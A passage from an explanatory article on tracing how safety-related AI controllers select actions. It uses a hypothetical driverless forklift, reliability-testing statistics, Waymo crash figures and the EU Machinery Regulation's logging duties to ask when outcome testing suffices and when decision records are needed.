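# Traceability of Action Selection in Safety-Related AI Control Systems

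## What it means to trace an action

Traceability of action selection is the ability to reconstruct, after the event, how an automatic controller came to take an action: what its sensors delivered, which options it had, why it selected one of them, and what any protective equipment did in the process. It matters most in safety-related control systems, whose failure or wrong action can cause injury or serious damage. Examples include the brake controller of a train and the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. According to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020), the Therac-25 gave patients doses hundreds of times higher than normal in at least six accidents between 1985 and 1987.

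The EU's Machinery Regulation (published on EUR-Lex) defines a safety function, in essence, as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk, so that the risk can grow if the function fails. For example, stopping a truck before it reaches a person is a safety function, but finding the shortest route to the loading dock is not. The Regulation includes software among possible safety components, so a program that monitors stopping distance can be one if a company sells it separately.

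Before a machine like this works near people, somebody has to show that it is safe enough. Verification means checking that the system meets its written requirements. If the requirement is to stop within 1.5 metres from full speed, engineers brake from full speed and measure. Validation means checking that a system which meets its requirements is also safe and fit for its real use. A truck that passes the braking test can still fail validation, for instance if the requirement was written for a dry floor and the loading dock is wet all winter. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes a draft transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, sums up verification as "is this system right?" and validation as "is this the right system?" A safety case then gathers the results into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe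 for a stated use. For example, the argument might be that a truck is safe among trained staff in aisles at least three metres wide, with a test report or a calculation supporting each step.

### How a controller chooses

Action selection is the process by which a controller chooses one of the actions available to it at a given moment. A thermostat does this with a single comparison. A mobile robot has too many possible motions to examine them all before its deadline, and its surroundings keep changing, so it needs a method of narrowing them down. If engineers write that method as rules, a reader can follow it line by line. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, either on data or by trial and error.

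Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error kind, shows what this does to tracing. In the standard formulation, which Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the controller observes a state $s$ at each time step and picks an action $a$ according to a policy $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of taking $a$ in $s$. Each action earns a numerical reward $r$. Training adjusts the policy so as to maximise the expected total

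$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy that comes out is a mapping from situations to actions, often in the form of a neural network. Nowhere in it is there an entry for a reason. The reward explains why training pushed the network one way or another, but a network that has finished training does not consult the reward when it chooses.

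Many designs therefore use a hybrid controller, which combines learned parts with written rules, planners or safety modules, so the action that reaches the wheels may not be the one a learned part proposed.

### A forklift brakes

An imaginary driverless forklift carries pallets through a warehouse. Cameras and a laser scanner, which measures the distance to whatever its beam meets, feed a learned planner that proposes a motion every 50 milliseconds. Each proposal goes to a rule layer that handles priorities, such as giving way to people, and then to a safety module, a component that checks a proposed action and can pass, change, block or replace it. This module compares the free distance ahead with the forklift's stopping distance. If there is too little room, it triggers a controlled stop. This stop is the forklift's fallback, the simpler, trusted behaviour that takes over from a rejected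 proposal. As a final backup, an emergency stop brakes the forklift when someone presses a red button.

Fisher and colleagues sort the decisions of autonomous systems into three layers. The lowest layer consists of reactions, the constant low-level response to the surroundings. The middle layer consists of explicit rules. The top layer consists of principles, for exceptional situations in which a rule may have to give way, as when a car crosses to the wrong side of the road to get round an obstacle. The forklift roughly fits this scheme but has no principles layer. When no rule covers a situation, it stops and waits for a person, so an investigator doesn't have to ask whether it broke a rule on purpose.

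Now suppose that the truck is doing 2 metres a second and brakes hard beside a rack. A supervisor wants to know why. To trace the action is to start at the brakes and walk back:

1. The brakes received an order for a controlled stop. Nobody had pressed the red button, so the order came from the safety module.
2. The safety module had in front of it a proposal to carry on at 2 metres a second. At that speed the truck covers 0.2 metres before the brakes bite and another metre while they slow it down; with a margin of 0.3 metres it needs 1.5. The scanner reported an object at 1.4. The module replaced the proposal with the stop. This is an intervention, the term for any occasion on which a safety module changes, blocks or replaces a proposed action.
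3. The rule layer had let the proposal through unchanged. Its give-way rule applies only when the planner reports a person nearby, and the planner had reported none.
4. The planner had ranked carrying on above slowing down. It had the same scanner reading as the safety module, and a camera image of a worker, half hidden behind the rack, stepping into the aisle.
5. The scanner and the cameras were working properly.

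The supervisor now knows that the safety module stopped the truck because a worker was 1.4 metres ahead. This raises the harder question of why the planner selected continued travel with a worker in the image. The stored inputs and outputs establish that it did, but they are not enough on their own to establish why.

Other causes could have produced the same braking. Loose shrink wrap might have been in front of the scanner, the planner might have recognised the worker and slowed down, or someone might have pressed the emergency stop. These cases look the same to a bystander, but loose shrink wrap needs to be swept up, while a planner that failed to recognise the worker needs retraining. Fisher and colleagues give the similar example of a speeding car, which may have a wrong belief about the speed limit or may have "judged" that briefly going too fast was the only way to avoid a crash. They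 conclude that certification sometimes has to consider why a system acted as well as what it did.

### One word for two things

In the forklift example, the supervisor used decision traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct how a running system selected one particular action. The stored data that make this possible are called the decision record.

Engineers also use the word "traceability" in an older, different sense. Development traceability is the set of documented links from each hazard and requirement to the design, code or data, and tests that address it. For the forklift, one chain might run from the hazard "truck strikes a person in an aisle" to a requirement to stop short of any obstacle, then to the safety module's code, then to braking tests on dry and wet floors, and finally to the safety case. That chain exists before the truck's first trip and is the same for every trip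 afterwards.

Standards and papers use "traceability" both for tracing how a system was developed and for tracing what it did, often without noting the difference. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) compares two official definitions. In ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, an international standard for software life cycles, traceability is the degree to which relationships can be established among things like requirements, system elements and tasks. In a design principle from NIST, the US standards institute, it means that a security-relevant action can be traced to the entity on whose behalf the system took it. In the EU legal text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, "traceability" refers to automatic logs of a running system. The logging requirement applies from December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. *Outlining Traceability*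 (2021), a survey of the principle in AI policy documents, deliberately covers both how a system worked and how and why people created it.

A manufacturer can have either kind of traceability without the other. Even with flawless development links, nobody can say why the truck braked on a particular occasion if there is no decision record. An investigator who has a detailed decision record knows what the truck did, but without development links has to guess which requirement, if any, the action was supposed to meet.

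Evidence that development traceability is useful does not show that tracing a system's actions is useful. In *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), Patrick Mäder reports the best-known experiment on development traceability. The 71 participants carried out programming tasks on two existing software projects, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. With the links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. That is a good reason to keep links between requirements and code, but the experiment did not test whether a log of a forklift's choices helps anyone find a fault.

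The two kinds depend on each other to identify what was running. A decision record that reads "planner proposed 2 m/s" is of little use if nobody can tell which version of the planner it was. Azarang describes a software delivery pipeline in which the identity field was empty in all fourteen evidence records of a build, and the one identifier that survived was the same for two different releases. The pipeline's own checks did not catch this. Michael Vierhauser and colleagues, in the same collection as Mäder, propose starting from the run-time monitor and linking each violation it detects to the requirements, source code and configuration files behind the violation. They observe that monitoring tools mostly detect violations and give little help with diagnosing them.

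A trace also has to cross the boundaries between components, which may come from different suppliers. Researchers on algorithmic accountability call this wider task decision provenance. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of a social network's recommendation system, summarises it as following the inputs to a decision and its effects from component to component, because inspecting the model alone is too narrow. In the forklift example, somebody who examined only the planner would find a proposal to drive on and no braking.

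### Seeing, reconstructing, explaining

Traceability is closely related to transparency and explanation, and the literature does not keep the three separate. Winfield and colleagues found no agreed definition of transparency. P7001 defines it broadly, as the transfer of honest and causally relevant information to someone in a form that person can use, and treats explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can follow. An EU expert group counted traceability as one part of transparency.

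Narrower senses are more useful for assessing a machine. A mechanism is transparent if an engineer can inspect it and see how it works. An action is traceable if an investigator can reconstruct how the controller selected it. An explanation is an account, given to someone, of why the controller selected the action. The forklift's rule layer is transparent, since anyone can read the rules, but its actions are untraceable if nobody stores its inputs. The planner is the reverse case, because replay can succeed even if nobody understands its network. In a replay, an engineer runs the controller again on the recorded inputs, using the exact version of the network, to see whether it selects the same action.

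Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez define the terms slightly differently, with traceability covering how a controller failed and explainability covering why it took the actions that led to the failure. They write that recording the state, action and reward at every time step gives basic traceability, but that finding the reasons may also require the controller's internal states. Safety assessors tend to want the reasons too. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* states that people must always be able to find out afterwards why an autonomous system made a decision, especially if the decision caused harm or could have done so. This is a principle, which a given controller may not be able to meet.

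A record or explanation of why a system acted has to be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the action and not just a plausible story. If the forklift's screen shows "Stopped: person ahead" when shrink wrap set off the scanner and a worker happened to be standing further down the aisle, the message is believable but wrong. P7001 comes close to this idea because it requires honest information, neither false nor deceptive, but a designer can build a display that gets the cause wrong without meaning to deceive. Its drafters debated whether a plain log is enough or whether people need an interpretation, and noted that an interpretation generated by the system can introduce errors. They also cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model, so an unfaithful explanation could well be worse than none.

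### Where a trace can end

The development trace for the forklift's rule layer ends at lines of code that a reviewer can compare with the requirement, but the planner has no such lines.

Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán took up this problem for self-driving cars in Antoniol and colleagues' collection. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, carmakers must show that the finished car meets every safety requirement. Suppose one requirement is to stop for crossing pedestrians, and a deep neural network does the image recognition. Engineers cannot review the network as they would review code, or test it exhaustively, and what it has learned may be spread over hundreds of millions of weights. The researchers named three possible end points for the link from the requirement, including particular parts of the network and the million pictures of pedestrians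 used to train it, but did not choose between them. Their paper was a research plan, written before the literature review and industry focus groups it proposed, so it has no results for ranking the options.

One option is to end the trace in a safety cage, a protective layer around the opaque component. On the forklift, this is the safety module. The requirement to stop short of an obstacle traces to a short piece of ordinary code and a set of braking tests, and engineers can verify both by familiar methods without knowing anything about the planner. However, a cage protects only against what it can sense and check. A scanner at shin height detects legs but misses someone leaning out from a ladder. The cage also doesn't correct the planner's fault, so after the cage prevents an injury to a worker in the aisle, the planner may make the same proposal again.

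Another approach is to trace the action through a human-readable model of the network. Engineers might fit a small decision tree to the planner's choices, with a branch such as "if an object is closer than 3 metres and probably a person, slow down", and link the requirement to that branch, which a reviewer can read. But the network controls the truck, and even if the tree agrees with it in 99 situations out of 100, the braking under investigation may be the exception. The trace is therefore reliable only if the tree is faithful to the network in that particular case.

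The trace can also end in the examples used to train and test the network. The requirement then points to labelled images of people in aisles, and an assessor can count how many show someone crouching, carrying boxes or half hidden behind a rack. If none show a half-hidden person, the supervisor has a promising lead on why the planner drove on. Tests are still needed to find out what the network learned, because the images show only what it had the chance to learn.

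The manufacturer can end the trace at different points for different requirements on the same machine. For "Stop short of any obstacle", the trace can end in the forklift's safety module. That module checks only stopping distance, so for "Slow down when people are near" the manufacturer has to add another check to the cage or follow the trace into the planner.

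## Deciding whether testing the outcomes is enough

Whether outcome testing is enough for a controller depends largely on how rare its failures have to be. Tracing requirements into a neural network and recording every choice costs money, so a forklift manufacturer might suggest simply running the trucks, counting how often they hurt or nearly hurt someone, and approving the design if the count is low enough. Driving examiners assess learners in much this way, watching how they drive without asking how their brains chose each turn of the wheel.

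### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose the forklift is allowed at most one dangerous failure per 10 million hours of operation. In IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, that rate separates the second and third of four safety integrity levels. The manufacturer hopes to show that the forklift meets this limit by running trucks until they have accumulated enough hours without a dangerous failure.

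Assume that dangerous failures happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of $r$ per hour. The probability of getting through $T$ hours without one is then

$$P(\text{no failure in } T \text{ hours}) = e^{-rT}$$

A fleet whose true rate is $r$ can still pass the test by luck, and this is the probability that it does. A worse fleet has a smaller chance. To claim a rate below $r$ "at 95% confidence", the manufacturer has to run the test long enough to bring the chance of a lucky pass down to 5%. Setting $e^{-rT} = 0.05$ and solving for $T$ gives

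$$T = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

For one failure in 10 million hours, $T$ is 30 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 forklifts, each running 4,000 hours a year, needs 7.5 years to accumulate that many. If one dangerous failure happens in that time, then by the same reasoning the requirement rises to about $4.7/r$ hours, which takes the fleet nearly 12 years.

| Tolerable rate of dangerous failures | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 forklifts | Time for 20 forklifts |
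|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3 days | 4.5 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 4 weeks | 3.75 years |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 9 months | 37.5 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 7.5 years | 375 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 750 years | 37,500 years |

Testing is a good way to support a modest claim. For example, setting a pallet down crooked once in 10,000 hours may be acceptable, and a large fleet can demonstrate that rate in three days.

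The calculation also assumes that the test hours resemble the hours to come, that somebody notices every dangerous failure, and that the trucks don't change. Manufacturers of learned controllers often break the last assumption. If the forklift's manufacturer updates the planner every three months, each version collects only a million hours, which supports a claim of about three failures per million hours, 30 times the target rate. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that even fine-tuning, a short round of extra training for a particular task, changes a network's weights and so makes earlier validation obsolete. If an update changes only the wording on the driver's screen, an engineer can argue that the earlier braking record still counts, but that argument depends on how the software works, which the test hours alone can't establish.

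This reasoning is older than today's learned controllers. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA set it out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) with aircraft in mind, where the target can be one failure in a billion hours. They showed that testing to that level takes impossibly long, and that two apparent shortcuts don't help. The first, extrapolating from the falling number of faults during debugging, also needs an impractical amount of testing. The second is to run several separately written programs and combine their outputs by voting. Their failure probabilities can be multiplied together only if the programs fail independently, and confirming independence at such low rates takes as long as testing the whole system. The forklift's manufacturer can't simply multiply the planner's failure rate by the safety module's either, because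 both use the same laser scanner and one dirty lens can affect both.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked a slightly different question in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993): what should someone expect of a system after watching it run for $t$ hours without failure? If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate (formally, if every rate is equally plausible beforehand), the probability of surviving another $s$ hours is

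$$P(\text{no failure in the next } s \text{ hours}) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

When $s = t$, this probability is one half, so seven and a half years without a failure give even odds of another seven and a half. To expect better odds, the observer needs grounds for confidence from before the test. Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual grounds, including good development practice, experience with similar products and mathematical proof, and found that none could justify confidence at the most extreme levels of reliability.

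Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the calculation to road vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car is no worse, its developer would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

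### Confidence from before the test

With conventional software, much of the prior confidence that Littlewood and Strigini wrote about comes from how engineers build the software. They know what each part should do and can read how it does it, and tests confirm or refute what they already have reason to believe. The question is how much of this confidence remains when part of the system is learned.

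The safety consultancy Adelard examined this for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which regulates nuclear safety in the UK. According to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), conventional assurance starts from a complete specification, a description of the right behaviour for every input, and it then relies on four further assumptions:

- Engineers can see the design and understand how the choices in it affect behaviour.
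- Because people designed the behaviour deliberately, reviewers can inspect it, trace it, verify it and validate it.
- Enough analysis and testing of the architecture and its components will find all the faults.
- Engineers can remove or mitigate the faults they find.

The forklift's safety module comes close to meeting all of these. Its specification is a comparison between two distances, and a reviewer can read the code in an afternoon. The planner fails the first, because nobody can write down the right motion for every possible camera image. Adelard observes that if somebody could, ordinary software could probably do the job. The developers instead write something general, such as "identify people", and collect training examples meant to express it. In practice those examples become the specification, and they may not match what the designers intended.

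In the usual development process, engineers split a system requirement into detailed ones, trace each into the design and code, and then test against them, starting with the most detailed. A learned component lacks these detailed requirements, so engineers can't trace design intent through to behaviour, and many of the usual checks have nothing to check against. Its failures are systematic in principle, since the same input to the same network should fail again. But nobody can describe in advance which inputs will fail, so Adelard finds it more practical to treat the failures as random. The established methods for random failures don't fit well either, because they trace a system failure back to the failure of a component.

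The planner is also difficult to repair, for a related reason. A programmer can correct a wrong number in the safety module and easily confine the effect, but if the manufacturer retrains the planner on pictures of half-hidden workers, the new weights affect its response to every picture, and it may get worse at something it used to do well. Adelard considers such side effects infeasible to predict for all but the simplest models.

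Black-box testing, which compares inputs with outputs and ignores what happens in between, also provides weaker evidence about the planner than about the safety module. Suppose the safety module stops the truck correctly for an object at 1.0 metres and again at 1.4. An engineer who has read the code can be sure that it will also do so at 1.2. The planner's correct answers on two nearly identical images don't guarantee a correct answer on an image between them, because a small change in a network's input can change its output sharply. Adelard therefore thinks that testing alone is very unlikely to give the confidence that nuclear safety requires. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology, likewise finds a gap between AI and conventional good practice that "alternative safety arguments" will have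 to fill.

This is a good argument that testing needs a supplement, but it doesn't establish that decision traces are the right one. Adelard itself recommends looking at the whole system around the AI component, including the people who supervise it, before analysing the component.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by university and industry engineers, argues that much of the difficulty attributed to learning comes from the open world. Developers of an automated car cannot foresee every situation on the road, whether they train its planner or write it by hand. The paper accepts that some problems are specific to learned components, including the opacity of large networks, their sensitivity to small changes in the input and the adequacy of the training data. The argument seems right, and it limits what tracing can achieve. Even with a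 perfect record of the planner's reasoning, engineers could not anticipate a situation that neither they nor the planner had met.

### The right action for the wrong reason

If everyone in the forklift's trials wore a yellow safety vest, the planner might have learned to slow down for yellow vests rather than for people. The trials could not distinguish the two, because the planner would behave identically either way, and neither could 30 million hours in warehouses with a strict dress code. If the planner had learned to slow down for vests, it might not slow down for a visiting electrician in a blue jacket.

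*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) documents a case of this. The researchers trained a controller to play a video game in which a character runs through a level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The controller became good at the game, and anyone who tested it on new levels of the same type would have concluded that it had learned to fetch the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the character often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

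*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to copy a human driver from video that includes the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict the braking very well from the lamp alone. When it has to drive by itself, the lamp comes on only after it has braked, so the network can't use the lamp to decide when to brake. The paper also cites driving experiments in which networks given the car's recent history predicted the human driver better on held-out recordings but drove worse, because they had learned to rely on the wrong cues.

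These cases support the demand for reasons, but less strongly than people sometimes suggest. Langosco and colleagues exposed the fault by moving the coin, which is itself an outcome test. A trial with someone in a blue jacket would expose the forklift's fault too, but someone has to think of that trial out of all the possible ones. If evidence about what the planner responds to is faithful, testers can use it to choose which trials to run.

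Sometimes the outcome is hard to classify. Adelard notes that an autonomous system may plan a sequence of actions whose first steps look so odd that a supervisor mistakes them for a failure. If the forklift reverses away from a rack for no visible reason, it may have a fault or it may be making room for another truck. Counting outcomes doesn't help until someone has decided whether this one is a failure.

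### The case for judging behaviour

There are still good arguments for testing what a controller does and ignoring the reasons for its actions. A truck's actions can injure people, whatever the reasons behind them. A standard for behaviour applies equally to hand-written and learned controllers, and it doesn't become obsolete when the industry changes its type of network. It also means the assessor doesn't have to rely on explanations that may be unfaithful.

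Testing by scenario also avoids much of the waiting in the calculation above, because most of the forklift's hours are uneventful. Suppose a half-hidden worker steps out in front of it once in 1,000 hours. To keep dangerous failures from this cause below one in 10 million hours, the forklift must fail in fewer than one in 10,000 such encounters. By the same $3/r$ rule, 30,000 staged encounters without a failure would support that at 95% confidence, and a simulator can run them in far less than 7.5 years. This approach depends on knowing how often such encounters happen and on staging them realistically, and it provides no evidence about scenarios missing from the list.

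European regulators have taken roughly this approach. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for type approval of fully automated vehicles, the official check that a model must pass before its manufacturer can sell it. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, identifies three ways the Regulation deals with systems that nobody can fully inspect. It restricts each system to defined operating conditions, tests how the whole vehicle behaves in scenarios instead of examining how particular components work, and extends the checks to public roads and the period after sale.

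Eriksson criticises the result, which he says turns the public into subjects of a continuing experiment. He concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainty about these vehicles and that regulators instead keep adjusting both the rules and the technology after the vehicles are on the market. If he is right, the European system is weak evidence that behavioural tests before sale are enough, though it suggests that regulators can work with such tests if they keep monitoring the vehicles afterwards. That monitoring is more useful when there is a record to examine.

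The British government's proposals go further towards judging behaviour. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must publish a statement of safety principles for deciding whether a self-driving vehicle may use the roads. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, proposes ten principles, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably. Together they are meant to make the vehicle as safe as a careful and competent human driver. None of them requires the vehicle's decisions to be explainable.

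The Department for Transport left explainability out of the draft principles because officials thought it belonged in another part of the regulatory framework. The department's 2025 *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence* calls explainability "a core enabler of regulating AI safety". Officials expected it to help the regulator of vehicles in use and the inspectors who will investigate incidents without assigning blame. The 2026 consultation repeats that it is "best dealt with elsewhere". The principles serve mainly to decide whether a vehicle may go on the road, and the department chose behaviours because assessors can test them at that point. The draft therefore uses behaviour for authorisation and leaves explanation for later, but it doesn't yet say what manufacturers will have to provide.

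In the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summary of responses to the 2025 exercise, 61% of those who answered the question agreed with this approach and 26% disagreed. The question also covered cyber security and the ability to drive without human monitoring, so the result does not isolate views on explainability. Those who wanted an explainability principle mostly argued that people will not trust a vehicle unless they understand why it acted as it did. Some also worried about ethical oversight and fairness. These concerns are reasonable but differ from the engineering argument that a test can miss a fault that a trace would reveal.

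The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. For some time, British deployments will be too small to yield statistically significant results, and collision figures arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle. Kalra and Paddock described the same problem. The department chose to test behaviour instead, which gives an answer sooner but leaves open how well that behaviour predicts how many injuries will occur.

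### What crash statistics can settle

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, no driverless fleet had come near 275 million miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, has now almost reached that distance. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five American urban areas. The company compares them with an average human driver covering the same distance in the same places:

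| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer (841 crashes) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer (357 crashes) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer (55 crashes) |

The last row is about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58, a gap too large to be plausibly explained by chance. Outside researchers have also found fewer crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American motor insurers' research institute, reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that this sample covered 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024.

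The statistics show that, on average, in these cities and on the types of street where they drove, Waymo's cars were involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The fleet also drives enough that if a new software release raised its injury crash rate to the human level, the change would show up within months. It added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. Over that distance, the human benchmark rate would produce about 190 injury crashes, and Waymo's own average rate would produce about 34.

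At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles of ordinary driving would produce only about three deaths. That is too few to reliably distinguish a fleet that is twice as safe as average from an average one. Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

Crash rates also vary between cities, which the averages don't show. In the insurers' study, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the robotaxis had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin they had a slightly higher crash rate than human drivers, though the sample was small. Waymo's more recent figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes over 21 million miles. The two Austin results use different measures and periods, so they don't contradict each other, but they are a reason for caution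 in applying a national average to a new city.

The choice of benchmark also matters. Waymo's figures for human drivers come from police reports, adjusted for unreported injury crashes, and they describe average drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or in old cars. The British standard is a careful and competent driver, which is harder to beat. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a related criticism, that the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking in modern cars. Crash totals can't resolve this, because they don't show whether the planner chose well or a protective layer corrected its mistakes.

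Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae. A fleet can have an excellent injury record and still repeat the same dangerous mistake, as Waymo's cars did when they passed stopped school buses. Aggregate injury figures cannot show why the mistake happened or whether a repair removed its cause.

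Waymo describes the totals as "retrospective validation" and says it uses the methods in its safety case, rather than the totals, to judge whether its system is ready. David Harkey, the president of the insurers' institute, accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but thinks current federal data collection is inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

### Which evidence suffices for which claim

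Outcome tests are enough on their own if the manufacturer can run the $3/r$ hours of testing that the tolerable failure rate $r$ requires, if the tested version is the one that goes on sale, and if the trial sites resemble the customers' sites. The forklift's manufacturer can use such tests to establish how often the truck drops a pallet or blocks an aisle. Staged scenarios extend the method to rarer events if the manufacturer can list the hazards and estimate how often each one arises. This is much easier in a closed warehouse with trained staff than on a public street.

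Fleet statistics are enough for outcomes that happen often enough to count and can be compared fairly with human performance. Because they are collected after deployment, they can justify keeping a truck in service or expanding the fleet, but not releasing the first truck. A small manufacturer may never collect enough data.

Code review and braking tests can be enough for the safety module. They justify certifying the module alone only if it can sense and prevent every hazard that matters.

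A complete and accurate decision record is enough to establish what the controller received, proposed and did on one occasion. Investigators need such a record to explain a particular injury or to find out whether two similar stops had the same cause. Even a thousand of these records don't establish a failure rate of one in 10 million hours, because they describe only occasions that have already occurred.

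The hardest claim to support is that a frequently updated planner will itself cause no more than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Testing takes too long, scenario tests leave out situations nobody thought to list, and the planner's design gives too little prior confidence to compensate. A manufacturer that needs a failure rate this low can assign the requirement to a simpler component, restrict where and how fast the truck drives, or make a weaker claim for the planner.

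## What laws and standards require

The forklift's manufacturer will soon have to keep some records, whatever its tests show. In the EU, these duties come mainly from the Machinery Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), it takes effect on 20 January 2027, replacing the Machinery Directive of 2006. Some older guides list 14 January, the date originally published and later corrected.

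### Two records under the Machinery Regulation

Annex III, section 1.2.1, sets out what a machine's control system must be able to do, and it contains two recording duties.

The first is a tracing log, required for machinery in general. It covers "data generated in relation to an intervention" and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine went on sale or into use. The log must stay available for five years after each upload.

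The other duty applies only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. These machines must record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of their software-based safety systems and keep the data for one year after collection.

Both records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate that the machine conforms to Annex III, when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This section gives no right of access to a supervisor who wants to know why the truck braked, or to an injured worker. It is also unclear whether the manufacturer may use the compulsory data to find and repair a fault. "Exclusively" probably limits the duty and does not forbid other uses, but a cautious manufacturer would keep a separate engineering log. The section also does not specify who looks after the data once the truck belongs to a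 customer, since it covers only what the manufacturer must build.

The Regulation doesn't define "intervention", but a draft European standard for the tracing log, prEN 50742 (CENELEC, *Safety of machinery*, 2026), defines it as an action or event that changes software or data and so modifies or interrupts the machine's behaviour. Uploading a new version of the forklift's safety module counts, and so does changing its safety margin from 0.3 metres to 0.2. The draft excludes actions that put the machine into a safe state, such as someone stepping through a light curtain. Under the draft, the tracing log therefore doesn't have to record when the safety module replaces the planner's proposal with a controlled stop.

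The draft requires little detail about each change. The log must record at least the type of change, some way to order events, such as a timestamp or running counter, and any deletion of the log. A version number or a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) is enough to identify the software. The log doesn't have to contain the program itself, so an engineer who wants to replay an old decision needs a separate archive. If digital logging isn't reasonably practicable, a broken seal can serve as evidence.

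The draft's storage rules require the log to contain at least the latest change of each type, but they also require every record to last five years. A manufacturer that overwrites older entries could therefore meet the first requirement and break the second. The draft's public enquiry closed in February 2026, and the standard was still unpublished when CENELEC's results went back to the committee. Only a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal gives manufacturers a presumption of conformity, so following the draft does not give them one.

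The one-year duty is closer to a decision record, but it applies to the safety systems, not the whole controller. On the forklift, the safety module has to record something like the obstacle at 1.4 metres, the required 1.5 metres and the stop order. If the planner has no safety function, the Regulation doesn't require a record of why it proposed to continue. If the manufacturer relies on the planner to slow down near people, recognising people becomes part of a safety function and the record has to cover it. The choice of where to end the development trace therefore also determines how much of the controller the compulsory record covers.

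Section 1.2.1 doesn't specify how often the machine must record data, in what format, or whether the data must include the options the controller rejected. The phrase "decision-making process" suggests that the data must cover more than the final command to the brakes, but it is unclear whether stored inputs and outputs would be enough.

The two retention periods can also end years apart. Suppose the truck injures someone on 1 February 2028 while running a safety module that the manufacturer uploaded in June 2027. The decision data from that day may be deleted after 1 February 2029, but the version log must be kept until June 2032. An authority that requests both in the spring of 2029 could learn which software was running but not what it decided.

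Two further provisions help with tracing. Section 1.1.9 requires a machine to identify the software it needs for safe operation and to supply that information at any time in an easily accessible form. This addresses decision records that don't show which version of the planner was running. Section 1.1.6 requires an autonomous machine, where relevant, to communicate its planned actions to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why". The machine must explain its next action comprehensibly but doesn't have to store the explanation, and the section contains no explicit test of whether the explanation is faithful.

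### Whether a frozen model is self-evolving

The forklift's planner learned from data. The manufacturer then froze the weights and installed the same network on every forklift. The one-year duty depends on whether such a network has "self-evolving behaviour", another term the Regulation does not define.

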